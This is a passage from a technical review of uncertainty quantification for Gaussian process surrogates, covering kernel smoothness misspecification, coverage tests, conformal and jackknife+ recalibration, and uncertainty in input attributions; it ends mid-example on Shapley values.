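*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) presents a more pessimistic theorem about errors at a single input. It assumes that the true function is a random draw from a GP, but that the modeller uses a different kernel. The wrong kernel gives the observed outputs the wrong weights in the prediction. The mean squared error is therefore the error that the best weights would leave, plus an excess that grows with the distance between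 the modeller's weights and the best ones.

Rivera separates this excess from the effect of estimating the kernel's settings. If the form of the kernel is right, imprecise estimates add an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. If the smoothness is wrong, Rivera proves that the excess tends to a positive constant, even as observations with known noise variance fill the input space. The theorem applies when seeing the whole function would be enough to tell the two kernels apart with certainty, as it is for Matérn kernels with different smoothness. The usual corrections for uncertain settings address only the part that shrinks, so a user's intervals would still be too narrow, whether they had 50 runs or 50,000.

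This theorem is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' work. For suitably regular functions of one input, their error bound implies that the whole prediction error vanishes as data accumulate, even if the kernel is too smooth. The excess is part of that error, so it should vanish too. Karvonen and colleagues prove a similar convergence for noise-free runs. The loss of coverage is better supported than a permanent excess error. With too smooth a kernel, the error can keep falling while the stated standard deviation falls faster, so the intervals contain the true value less often even though the predictions improve.

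### Estimating smoothness from the same data

The obvious remedy is to estimate the smoothness or the length scale from the data. Theorists study this in the Gaussian white-noise model, an idealised form of regression in which the modeller observes the function at every input, with noise. Here $n$ measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The model represents the function as a list of coefficients, one for each frequency, and the modeller observes each coefficient with noise of variance $1/n$.

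The results concern credible balls. A 95% credible ball contains every function within a certain overall distance of the prediction, with that distance chosen so that the ball holds 95% of the posterior probability. Pion and Vazquez summarise a 2015 theorem by Szabó and colleagues for priors whose smoothness is estimated by maximum likelihood. The resulting predictions are nearly as accurate as any method can achieve across different degrees of smoothness, but the balls cannot reach their stated coverage for every function in a standard smoothness class. Coverage can recover if the class is restricted to sufficiently regular functions.

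Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, note that no statistical method can produce sets that cover every function across a range of smoothness and are also as small as possible for each. A rough function's fine detail may be too faint to detect through the noise, so its data look like those of a smoother function. A set small enough to suit the smoother function will then miss the rough one.

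One solution is to assume that functions have no hidden detail of this kind. Self-similar functions satisfy a strong version of this assumption, because their squared coefficients fall steadily, at a rate close to $i^{-1-2\beta}$, where $i$ is the frequency and $\beta$ the smoothness. But Hadji and Szabó show that the coverage of the credible ball still tends to zero for every self-similar function when the kernel is a close relative of the squared-exponential kernel and maximum likelihood sets the length scale.

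The failure comes from the kernel's extreme smoothness. The prior gives coefficient $i$ a variance of $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, where a larger $a$ means a shorter length scale. This variance falls exponentially, much faster than the function's coefficients. The surrogate estimates the coefficients up to a cut-off $I$ of about $a\log(n/a)$ and sets the rest almost to zero, with almost no stated uncertainty. The squared radius of the ball is then roughly $I/n$, which comes from noise in the estimated coefficients, while the squared error from the remaining coefficients is roughly $I^{-2\beta}$. Maximum likelihood makes $a$ too small, so the cut-off comes too early, and the squared error exceeds the squared radius by a factor that grows at least like $\log n$. Coverage therefore tends to zero unless the modeller inflates the radius by a factor that grows at least like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

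Most users read intervals at single inputs, and a credible ball that misses the true function does not show where the prediction is wrong. Hadji and Szabó therefore also simulated ordinary noisy regression with the squared-exponential kernel, using 100 datasets of each size. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals covered the true value 98% of the time at one input, 84% at another, and 1% at the function's maximum. With 1,000 observations, the figures were 97%, 57% and 0%. Coverage failed at the maximum because the prediction was too smooth and underestimated the peak at both sample sizes.

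They prove three positive results:

- For analytic functions, which are smooth enough to suit this kernel, multiplying the radius by a large enough constant is sufficient.
- Multiplying the radius by a constant times $\log n$ gives coverage for a broad class of functions with "polished tails", whose high-frequency detail is never large compared with the detail just below it.
- Multiplying the estimate of $a$ by $\log n$, which shortens the length scale, gives coverage for self-similar functions once the modeller also widens the ball by a constant factor.

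In the simulation with 100 observations, the logarithmic inflation raised the average interval width from 0.40 to 1.82 and coverage at the maximum from 1% to 96%. Adjusting the length scale gave a width of 0.75 but only 35% coverage at the maximum. For a user with 50 noisy runs, $\log n$ is 3.9, so an inflated 95% interval would extend 7.7 standard deviations on each side. Even an interval that wide has no guaranteed coverage, because the theorem concerns the limit of large $n$ and does not specify the size of the extra constant needed. Hadji and Szabó also suggest switching to a Matérn kernel, which did better in their plots but took longer to compute.

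### Noise-free runs with a fitted scale

Many simulators are deterministic, so the white-noise results do not apply to them directly. Karvonen and colleagues study $n$ noise-free runs of one fixed function when the modeller fits only the kernel's overall scale by maximum likelihood. They show that, for every function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the error at any input can exceed the fitted standard deviation by at most a factor of order $\sqrt n$.

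The proof is short. The GP prediction $m$ is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the runs, so its norm cannot exceed that of the true function $f$. The fitted scale turns out to be

$$\hat\tau=\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the earlier outputs 1 and 2, that is $2.02/\sqrt2=1.43$. The worst-case bound limits the error to $\lVert f\rVert\,\sigma(x)$, while the fitted standard deviation is $\hat\tau\,\sigma(x)$. Dividing one by the other gives

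$$\frac{|f(x)-m(x)|}{\hat\tau\,\sigma(x)}\le\sqrt n\,\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}.$$

The norm of $m$ never falls as the user adds runs, so the right-hand side grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

With the tighter worst-case bound, which replaces $\lVert f\rVert$ with $\sqrt{\lVert f\rVert^2-\lVert m\rVert^2}$, the limit depends only on $n$ and on the share of the function's squared norm that the prediction has captured. For 50 runs it gives:

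| Share of squared norm captured | Largest possible error, in fitted standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14.1 |
| 50% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 0.7 |

If the surrogate has captured at least 93%, the largest possible error is below 1.96 standard deviations, so the 95% intervals contain the true value at every input. But the user cannot calculate this share without knowing $\lVert f\rVert$.

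Fitting the scale helps most when the function is too rough to belong to the kernel's space. Suppose a function of one input has two fewer derivatives than the kernel's space requires. With a fixed scale, the ratio of the error to the standard deviation could grow as fast as $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of runs. A fitted scale increases with $n$ because the function is rough, and the ratio then grows no faster than about $\sqrt n$, apart from logarithms. For 50 runs, these growth factors are 2,500 and 7, ignoring constants. Karvonen and colleagues prove this for evenly spread inputs and functions whose degree of roughness is exactly known.

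The $\sqrt n$ factor is an upper limit and may be pessimistic. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, which used a GP to estimate the integral of a function, the error shrank about as fast as the standard deviation for functions inside the kernel's space, while the intervals were overconfident for rougher functions. For very smooth functions, they prove that the error shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the intervals become needlessly wide. Their theorems do not cover the case where the length scale is fitted at the same time, as most users do.

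Wang proves that, for Matérn kernels and noise-free runs, intervals with a maximum-likelihood scale are not reliable across all functions in the kernel's space. Intervals count as reliable here if the ratio of error to interval width, averaged over inputs, stays below a single constant for all the functions as runs accumulate. The average can give extra weight to large ratios. If it gives them enough weight, the intervals fail this test even when the functions are limited to a norm of at most 1. With the ordinary root-mean-square average, they fail if the limit on the norm grows with the number of runs.

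This is because the worst-case bound would require a scale close to $\lVert f\rVert$, but the formula for $\hat\tau$ gives a scale of at most $\lVert f\rVert/\sqrt n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Multiplying every interval by a fixed number cannot compensate for that. Wang finds that with noisy data, either the intervals are unreliable in the root-mean-square sense or the predictions converge more slowly than the best possible rate.

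Wang's result does not mean that the intervals for any particular simulator are bad. The worst function can change with the number of runs, whereas Karvonen and colleagues can find intervals that are too wide because they follow one function throughout. A large average ratio can also come from big errors at a few inputs, even when the intervals contain the true values at most of the others. A small ratio, however, limits how often the intervals can fail. If the root-mean-square error is one standard deviation, at most 26% of inputs can lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from their predictions, so coverage across inputs is at least 74%.

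No theorem in this section guarantees that a 95% interval has 95% coverage for someone who has 50 runs of a deterministic simulator and a fitted kernel. They have to measure the coverage on runs not used to fit the surrogate.

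## Coverage tests and methods of recalibration

A Gaussian process (GP) surrogate can predict accurately but give inaccurate uncertainty estimates. On six standard test functions, 95% intervals contained between 88% and 100% of the true outputs. In simulations with a kernel that was far too smooth, coverage fell as low as 62%. Recalibration usually brings overall coverage closer to the stated level. However, most methods multiply every predictive standard deviation by roughly the same factor, so they keep the GP's pattern of high and low uncertainty even where that pattern is wrong.

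### Measures of calibration

Engineers have to measure coverage at fresh inputs, because a noise-free GP's intervals at the original runs have zero width and always contain the true output. For a perfectly calibrated 95% interval, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 50 independent test inputs and about 0.3 with 4,000.

Coverage may be right at one level and wrong at others, so Pion and Vazquez also report the integrated absolute error (IAE), which is the absolute gap between stated and measured coverage, averaged over all levels from 0 to 100%. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 0.5. If the errors are normal, the IAE is 0.20 whether their standard deviation is twice the stated value or half of it, so the IAE cannot be used to distinguish an overconfident surrogate from an overcautious one.

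For each test input, the probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the surrogate gave to outputs below the true one. If the prediction is 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and the true output is 13, the PIT value is 0.93. Over many inputs, a calibrated surrogate has PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Intervals that are too narrow push the values towards 0 and 1 and give a U shape, while intervals that are too wide give a hump in the middle. If the surrogate tends to predict too low, the values pile up near 1.

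A flat PIT histogram does not guarantee sensible predictions. Pion and Vazquez give an example in which the true function is a constant $c$ and the inputs $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The surrogate predicts $c+\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. Its PIT values are exactly uniform, so its coverage over the inputs is perfect at every level. Yet the prediction is exactly right at $x=0.5$ and wrong by 3.1 at $x=0.999$, and the standard deviation is the same at both, so it gives no information about where the errors are.

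When fresh runs are too expensive, engineers can leave out one run at a time, predict its output from the others, and divide the error by the predictive standard deviation. With fixed hyperparameters, these standardised leave-one-out residuals need no refitting:

$$R_i=\frac{f_i-m_{-i}(x_i)}{\sigma_{-i}(x_i)}=\frac{(K^{-1}\mathbf f)_i}{\sqrt{(K^{-1})_{ii}}}$$

The subscript $-i$ marks a prediction made without run $i$. In the earlier example with outputs of 1 and 2 at inputs 0 and 1, the residuals are −0.27 and 1.75. Calibrated residuals should look roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution. Pion and Vazquez caution that this check uses the same runs twice, so it can be misleading about coverage at new inputs.

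A reliability diagram tests whether the variance distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. The analyst sorts the test predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation, then compares the stated standard deviation in each bin with the actual spread of the errors. Holzenkamp and colleagues add the average error in each bin. Without it, the diagram would not show when every prediction in a bin was too low by the same amount.

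### Accurate predictions with miscalibrated intervals

In 2024 Pion and Vazquez tested many settings of the scale and length scales on the Goldstein-Price function, a standard test function of two inputs that rises very steeply in parts of its range. They took 150 runs at random inputs and tested each setting on 1,500 new inputs. The settings chosen by restricted maximum likelihood, a close variant of the usual method, gave nearly the lowest prediction error but did not give good calibration. No setting they tried brought the IAE to zero.

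The shape of the error distribution helps explain why. When Pion and Vazquez repeated the test with 40 runs, 90% intervals covered 85% of the true outputs and 95% intervals covered 88%. The 95% intervals were a fifth wider but covered only three more percentage points instead of five, because many of the misses lay far outside. Most errors were small relative to the stated standard deviation, and a few were very large. Changing the scale can correct the coverage at one level, but it cannot make the errors normally distributed.

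The kernel's smoothness also affects the IAE. Pion and Vazquez (2024) tested six functions with 20 runs per input variable, 1,100 test inputs and 40 repetitions. The IAE ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 with a fairly rough Matérn kernel of order 1.5, from 0.05 to 0.12 with order 5.5, and from 0.05 to 0.24 with order 9.5. For normal errors, an IAE of 0.25 means the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of about 2.4.

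Rivera measured what happens when the kernel is smoother than the function. The simulations drew random functions of two inputs from a GP and observed them with noise at 36, 49 or 100 inputs. Rivera then fitted a squared-exponential kernel and checked the 95% intervals at three other inputs, repeating each case 1,000 times. The ranges below cover all sample sizes, both layouts of the runs and all three test inputs:

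| Kernel that generated the function | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, as fitted | 89–95% |
| Matérn, order 2.5 | 84–92% |
| Matérn, order 1.5 | 76–89% |
| Matérn, order 0.5 | 62–76% |

Adding runs barely changed coverage for the roughest functions. At the centre of a regular grid, coverage was 62% with 36 runs and 63% with 100. With 100 runs, the mean squared error at the centre was more than four times the stated variance.

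Coverage was usually worst at the centre, where runs surround the query and the GP's estimated uncertainty is lowest. With order 1.5 and 100 runs on a grid, the actual mean squared errors were 0.28 at the centre and 0.29 and 0.26 at the two inputs nearer the edge. The average interval was 1.48 wide at the centre and about 1.60 at the other two. An engineer comparing the widths would have trusted the central prediction more, although it was only about as accurate as the other two.

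### Testing the errors together

Coverage treats each test input separately, but a GP also predicts how the errors at different inputs are correlated. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, test all the errors together with the Mahalanobis distance

$$\chi^2=\mathbf e^\top C^{-1}\mathbf e,$$

where $\mathbf e$ is the list of errors at $p$ test inputs and $C$ their predicted covariance matrix. If the surrogate is right, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of $p$.

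Suppose two test inputs are close together, their errors have a predicted correlation of 0.9, and each error is one standard deviation in size. If the errors have the same sign, their squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05, which is unremarkable. If they have opposite signs, it is 20, and the probability of a value at least that large is about 0.00005 under the model. In that case, the function is changing much faster between the two inputs than the kernel allows. A coverage test would not reveal this, because both true outputs fall inside their 95% intervals.

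The distance can be close to $p$ even when some errors are too large and others are too small. Graziani and Ngom therefore also transform the errors into uncorrelated ones, divide each by its predicted standard deviation, and check whether the resulting probabilities are uniformly distributed.

Graziani and Ngom tried both checks on noisy data from a function drawn with a Matérn kernel of order 1.5, using 80 held-out points. A squared-exponential kernel gave predictions that stayed fairly close to the true function, but the distance was 129, which has a probability of 0.0004. A Matérn kernel of order 2.5 gave 85.8 and the correct kernel 80.7, both plausible values. Eighty points were enough to reject the badly wrong kernel but not the slightly wrong one. They add that a test validates a kernel only for the kind of inputs it uses. Widely spaced test points, for example, provide little evidence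 about predictions over short distances.

They became interested in the problem when one of their own algorithms, Targeted Adaptive Design, failed. It searches for manufacturing settings that give a product the desired properties, and uses a GP's predictive distribution to choose new trials. On artificial problems with known solutions, early versions approached the right settings and then circled them for many iterations. In one run that took 136 iterations, the Mahalanobis distances were often implausibly large or small.

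Graziani and Ngom changed the algorithm to add another term to the kernel and refit after repeated implausible distances. It then converged in 18 iterations. The richer kernel probably improved the predictions as well as their uncertainty, so calibration may not fully explain the gain. Still, the distance had revealed a fault that was wasting most of the trials.

### Good average coverage and hidden bias

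Holzenkamp and colleagues tested their GPs for molecular energies on five molecules, from benzene to porphyrin, using two descriptions of the atomic positions. For each molecule, they trained a GP on 1,000 randomly chosen configurations and compared its predictions with the energies of many other configurations.

In nearly every case, the GP's standard deviation was well calibrated when averaged over all the predictions. It did much better than two alternatives that train several GPs on different subsets of the data and estimate uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. The simpler alternative trains two GPs, each on half the data, and its errors were almost the same size whether the estimated uncertainty was high or low.

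The reliability diagrams showed a bias in the high-uncertainty predictions that was not visible in the average. The errors of these predictions were roughly normally distributed, often with a spread close to the stated standard deviation, but their mean was far from zero, so they were much larger than the GP implied.

A small group of biased predictions barely affects overall coverage. Suppose 5% of the predictions are too low by two standard deviations on average. Their 95% intervals will contain the true value only 48% of the time. If the other intervals have 97.5% coverage, overall coverage is still 95%.

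Holzenkamp and colleagues attribute such bias to wrong assumptions in the model, and point out that the model itself can hardly be used to measure these flaws. One possible cause is that predictions far from the training data revert towards the prior mean, which here is roughly the average energy. If unusual configurations tend to have unusually high energies, these predictions will tend to be too low.

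The bias usually grew with the standard deviation, so Holzenkamp and colleagues conclude that a high standard deviation can identify poor predictions, but that it should not be read as an error range without further knowledge.

They then tested whether the standard deviation helps to choose training data. Starting from 200 random configurations, they repeatedly added the one with the highest standard deviation. In most cases the average error was higher than with random choice. It was about equal only for benzene and porphyrin under one of the two descriptions, the cases without a marked bias at high uncertainty. But the largest error in the test set fell for every molecule except aspirin.

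When Holzenkamp and colleagues added the configuration with the largest actual error each time, the average error fell well below that of random choice. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows that better choices were possible.

Selection by the GP's variance kept adding configurations far from those already in the training set, at the edges of the dataset. This removed the large bias there but left more bias in the crowded middle, where most of the test cases were. For aspirin, the surrogate was worse after 800 additions than with the original 200 configurations. Because the hyperparameters were fixed and the variance does not depend on outputs, the energies computed along the way did not affect which configurations were added next. Holzenkamp and colleagues note that a training set that covers the edges may still be better for extrapolation.

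### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption of normal errors with the errors that a model has actually made. It works with any kind of model. Suppose engineers fit a surrogate and then do nine further runs, at inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as their future queries:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
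| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The GP's own 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the prediction and would have covered only six of the nine outputs. To get a conformal 80% interval, the engineers divide each run's absolute error by its predicted standard deviation and rank the nine ratios. They use the eighth smallest, 1.8, because 80% of ten (the number of runs plus one) is 8. The conformal interval then extends 1.8 standard deviations on each side. If the surrogate predicts 12 at a new input with a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval runs from 11.64 to 12.36. With a standard deviation of 1, it runs from 10.2 to 13.8.

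The proof of coverage is a counting argument. The ratio at the new input arose in the same way as the other nine, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% probability of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the true output. The proof does not depend on the kernel or on normal errors.

With few runs, intervals at high coverage levels can't be finite. A 95% interval would need the tenth smallest of nine ratios, which doesn't exist, so it would be infinitely wide. The engineers need at least 19 runs for a finite 95% interval.

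The engineers could also have skipped the division by the standard deviation. The eighth smallest error is 1.0, so the interval would be 11 to 13 at every input where the surrogate predicts 12, with the same 80% guarantee. The width of conformal intervals shows where data are thin only if the engineers build the GP's standard deviation into them.

### Jackknife+ and full conformal intervals for GPs

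Setting aside nine runs is expensive when each takes ten hours. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, avoid this by adapting an existing method called jackknife+. For a 90% interval from 40 runs, it works as follows:

1. Leave out run $i$, predict its output from the other 39, and divide the size of the error by the predictive standard deviation to get the ratio $r_i$.
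2. At the new input $x$, use the same 39 runs to compute the two endpoints $m_{-i}(x)-r_i\,\sigma_{-i}(x)$ and $m_{-i}(x)+r_i\,\sigma_{-i}(x)$.
3. Repeat this for all 40 runs, which gives 40 lower endpoints and 40 upper ones.
4. Take the fourth smallest lower endpoint and the 37th smallest upper endpoint as the interval.

The older jackknife method centres every interval on the prediction from all the runs, and it can fail if removing a single run changes the predictions a lot. Jackknife+ allows for this by using the 40 separate predictions, but its guarantee is weaker than that of the basic conformal method. Its 90% intervals are guaranteed only to have at least 80% coverage, although in practice their coverage is usually close to 90%.

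Jaber and colleagues found that the widths of these intervals correlated significantly with the surrogate's actual errors. They suggest using the intervals to judge a surrogate's quality and to choose between kernels. They applied the method to a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors.

Papadopoulos developed a different version for GPs, which Pion and Vazquez describe. It adds each possible output at the new input to the data in turn, as if it were a real run, and recomputes all the leave-one-out ratios. An output stays in the interval unless its ratio ranks among the largest. This full conformal method guarantees 90% coverage. Most models would need a new fit for every candidate output, but a GP's predictions are linear in the outputs, so Papadopoulos could compute the intervals efficiently.

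In Pion and Vazquez's 2024 tests, the two methods gave similar results. The table compares jackknife+ with the GP's own intervals in four cases:

| Function | Kernel order | GP's IAE | Jackknife+ IAE | GP's 90% width | Jackknife+ 90% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Branin | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 14 | 8.7 |
| Becker | 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.0064 | 0.013 |
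| Goldstein-Price | 9.5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 29,000 | 45,000 |

Before recalibration, the GP's intervals were too wide with the rough kernel and too narrow with the smooth one, which is consistent with the theorems on smoothness. Recalibration narrowed the rough kernel's intervals, which were more than a little too wide for the Park function, at twice the necessary width. Recalibration helps little when the GP is already doing well. For Branin with the smoothest kernel, it slightly worsened the IAE, from 0.08 to 0.09.

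### Recalibrating the whole distribution

Optimisation algorithms often need a full probability distribution for the output, not just an interval at one level. In 2025 Pion and Vazquez proposed two ways to get such a distribution.

CPS-GP builds the distribution from the signed leave-one-out residuals. For each run $i$, it finds the output at the new input $x$ whose standardised residual would equal that of run $i$. With fixed hyperparameters there is exactly one such value, $c_i$. If run $i$ has little weight in the prediction at $x$, Pion and Vazquez's formula reduces to

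$$c_i\approx m(x)+R_i\,\sigma(x).$$

The $n$ values divide the possible outputs into $n+1$ segments, and each segment gets the same probability. With 40 runs, the true output lies above the highest value with probability 1/41. This gives the exact conformal guarantee at every level. But the distribution rises in steps, which makes it awkward to use in algorithms that rely on formulas for the normal distribution. With few runs, its 95% intervals can also be infinite.

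BCR-GP gives a smooth distribution. It keeps the GP's prediction and standard deviation but replaces the normal curve with a generalised normal one, which has one parameter for its width and another for the weight of its tails. It fits both to the leave-one-out residuals. Because a few dozen residuals leave the parameters uncertain, it draws many pairs from their posterior distribution and, under its cautious rule, picks a pair with a larger variance than 90% of them. It does not guarantee coverage, and its accuracy depends on whether the residuals are typical of the errors at new inputs and whether the generalised normal curve fits them.

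Pion and Vazquez compared the methods with a Matérn kernel of order 2.5, 20 runs per input variable, 4,000 test inputs and 100 repetitions. The 95% intervals had the following average coverage:

| Function (number of inputs) | GP | Jackknife+ | CPS-GP | BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein-Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Ackley (4) | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
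| Dixon-Price (4) | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

All three methods improved calibration most on Goldstein-Price and Branin, where the unmodified GP was worst calibrated. There was little to correct on the other functions. Across all levels, CPS-GP was slightly worse calibrated than the unmodified GP on Dixon-Price and Rosenbrock.

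The reported widths for BCR-GP and CPS-GP are harder to interpret because, on Branin, both methods reduced coverage from 100% but produced intervals that were, on average, about twice as wide as the GP's. BCR-GP can reduce coverage only by narrowing the intervals in at least some repetitions, so a few extremely wide intervals may have inflated its average. Jackknife+ intervals on the same function were 42% narrower than the GP's.

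### Limits of the conformal guarantee

The guarantee, like any coverage figure, is an average over inputs. If 5% of the queries fell on the booster's Mach 1 ridge, 95% intervals could miss the true lift at every one of those queries and still meet the guarantee.

The 80% coverage is also an average over datasets, and the engineers in the worked example have only one set of nine runs. If those runs happen to have small errors, all their later intervals will be too narrow. Across different sets of nine runs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and a 7% chance of being below 60%. With 99 runs, the standard deviation falls to 4 points.

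The counting argument also holds only if the runs and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent random draws of the inputs satisfy this, but engineers often spread the runs evenly, or add them where the variance is high, as NASA did in its second campaign. An emergency re-entry at an unplanned angle is not a random draw from the planned flight conditions either, so the guarantee would not apply when the ground crew needed it most. Pion and Vazquez suggest giving more weight to the residuals of runs that resemble the expected queries, which works only if the engineers know what those queries will be.

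Fitting the hyperparameters on the same runs breaks exchangeability in another way, because the hyperparameters then suit the existing runs better than the new one. Pion and Vazquez measured the effect on a Hartmann function with six inputs, the hardest case for CPS-GP in their study. Average coverage matched the stated levels when they fitted the hyperparameters on a separate dataset, but coverage was worse when they used the same runs, especially with few runs. The difference almost vanished beyond about 120 runs.

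Splitting the runs into one group for fitting and another for prediction would restore the guarantee, but with 60 runs, an even split raised the typical prediction error from 0.30 to 1.03 and left calibration about the same. Pion and Vazquez therefore used all the runs for both steps in their main comparison and gave up the exact guarantee, so the coverages in the table above are only empirical.

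### Whether recalibrated intervals still show where data are thin

A BCR-GP interval extends $q\,\sigma(x)$ on each side of the prediction, with the same multiplier $q$ at every input, so recalibration preserves the ratio of the GP's interval widths between any two inputs. An engineer can still trace a wide interval to a gap between runs, or find the input variable that separates the query from the data. They can also work out which further run would narrow the interval most, as long as the new run does not change $q$ much. Jackknife+ and CPS-GP behave in nearly the same way, because they also scale their residuals by the GP's standard deviation.

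The faults in the pattern also remain. Like a fitted scale, $q$ widens the intervals everywhere when the residuals are large in one region. In Rivera's simulations, a single multiplier large enough for the centre would make the intervals near the edges too wide. BCR-GP leaves the predictions unchanged, so it does not remove the kind of bias that Holzenkamp and colleagues found.

Rivera proposes a correction that can differ between regions. The method repeatedly splits the data into five parts, predicts each part from the other four, and divides the squared error at each run by the stated variance, after subtracting an estimate of the noise. A ratio of 3 means the squared error was three times as large as the GP predicted. Single ratios are very noisy, so the method limits them to between 0.5 and 4 and averages them over neighbouring runs. It then multiplies the variance at each new input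 by the local average, and widens the intervals further if the errors have heavy tails.

This correction lets the outputs affect the uncertainty locally, even with a stationary kernel. An engineer could also map the ratios to see where the surrogate's errors are larger than its kernel implies, which the GP's own variance cannot show. For the roughest functions, the correction raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 62–76% to 80–92%. Coverage stayed below 95% partly because the centre needed a factor of about 4.3 and the method allows at most 4. When the kernel was already correct, coverage rose to between 96% and 100%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

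## Attributing uncertainty to inputs

Attribution methods can estimate how uncertain each input's effect on a surrogate's prediction is, or identify which inputs make the prediction uncertain. Most attribution methods for Gaussian processes (GPs) do the first. CLUE, one of the earliest methods to do the second, was built for neural networks. Neither kind of method reliably reveals a wrong kernel, because when the hyperparameters are fixed, the reported uncertainty does not depend on the simulator's outputs.

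### Uncertain attributions in a linear model

In a linear model $f(\mathbf x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, an attribution compares the prediction at $\mathbf x$ with the prediction at a baseline $\mathbf b$, a reference input such as the planned flight condition. The two differ by the sum of the terms $a_i=w_i(x_i-b_i)$, so $a_i$ is the natural attribution to input $i$. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, begin with this model because the uncertainty is easy to derive. Suppose the weights have a normal prior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the noise variance is $\sigma_n^2$, and the rows of $X$ are the inputs of the runs. After the runs, the weights have covariance

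$$\Sigma'=\left(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}X^\top X\right)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying a weight by a fixed number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(a_i)=\Sigma'_{ii}\,(x_i-b_i)^2.$$

With one input, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 1 and three runs at $x=1$, the weight's posterior variance is $1/(1+3)=0.25$. If the baseline is zero, the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a query at $x=1$, but 1.5 for a query at $x=3$. A large standard deviation may therefore mean only that the query is far from the baseline.

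An attribution can also be uncertain when the prediction is not. Suppose speed and angle rose by equal amounts in every run, and the runs have determined $w_1+w_2$ almost exactly. If the weights had independent priors with variance 1, each still has a variance of 0.5. At the query $(1,1)$, the prediction is almost certain, but each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.71 because the runs don't separate the effects of the two inputs.

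### Integrated gradients

In a nonlinear model, the effect of an input changes from place to place. Integrated gradients, a method first developed for neural networks, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the query:

$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf b+t(\mathbf x-\mathbf b)\big)\,dt$$

The attributions add up to $f(\mathbf x)-f(\mathbf b)$. An example is the test function $f=x_1^2+2x_2-x_1x_2$ from *Explainable Attribution using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman, 2024), which equals 4 at $(2,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. Along the line $(2t,t)$ between these points, the slope in $x_1$ is $3t$, which averages 1.5, and $x_1$ changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. The slope in $x_2$ is $2-2t$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.

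Under a GP, both the function and its slopes are uncertain. Differentiating, averaging along a line and multiplying by a constant are linear operations, so they keep jointly normal quantities jointly normal. Butler and colleagues use this to prove that each attribution is itself a GP and to derive its mean and variance. An input's attribution has zero variance when the query and the baseline have the same value for that input.

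They fitted a GP to 500 noisy outputs of $\sin(x_1)\sin(2x_2)$ and found that the standard deviations of the attributions to both inputs grew as the query moved away from the baseline. They do not report how often the intervals contained the true attributions, which can be computed for this function. In a second experiment, they used 30 measurements to predict how long breast cancer patients would remain free of disease, with the average patient as the baseline. The GP attributed its predictions to only a few measurements, and larger attributions were more uncertain.

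The theorem applies only to kernels smooth enough to differentiate, which rules out $\exp(-|x-x'|)$. The squared-exponential kernel has the simplest exact formulas, but it gave overconfident intervals in Rivera's simulations whenever the function was rougher than the kernel. With other kernels, users can replace the integral with a sum over points on the line, so they don't have to choose a kernel for its convenient formulas.

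### Shapley values and GP-SHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among players according to what each one adds. For a prediction, the players are the inputs. Each subset of inputs has an expected output, computed with those inputs fixed at the query's values while the others vary. An input's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that input is fixed, averaged over all orders of fixing the inputs.

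Lu and colleagues draw $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25. For their function and the query $(2,1)$, the expected outputs are:

| Inputs fixed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| $x_1=2$ | 4 |
| $x_2=1$ | 3 |
| Both | 4 |

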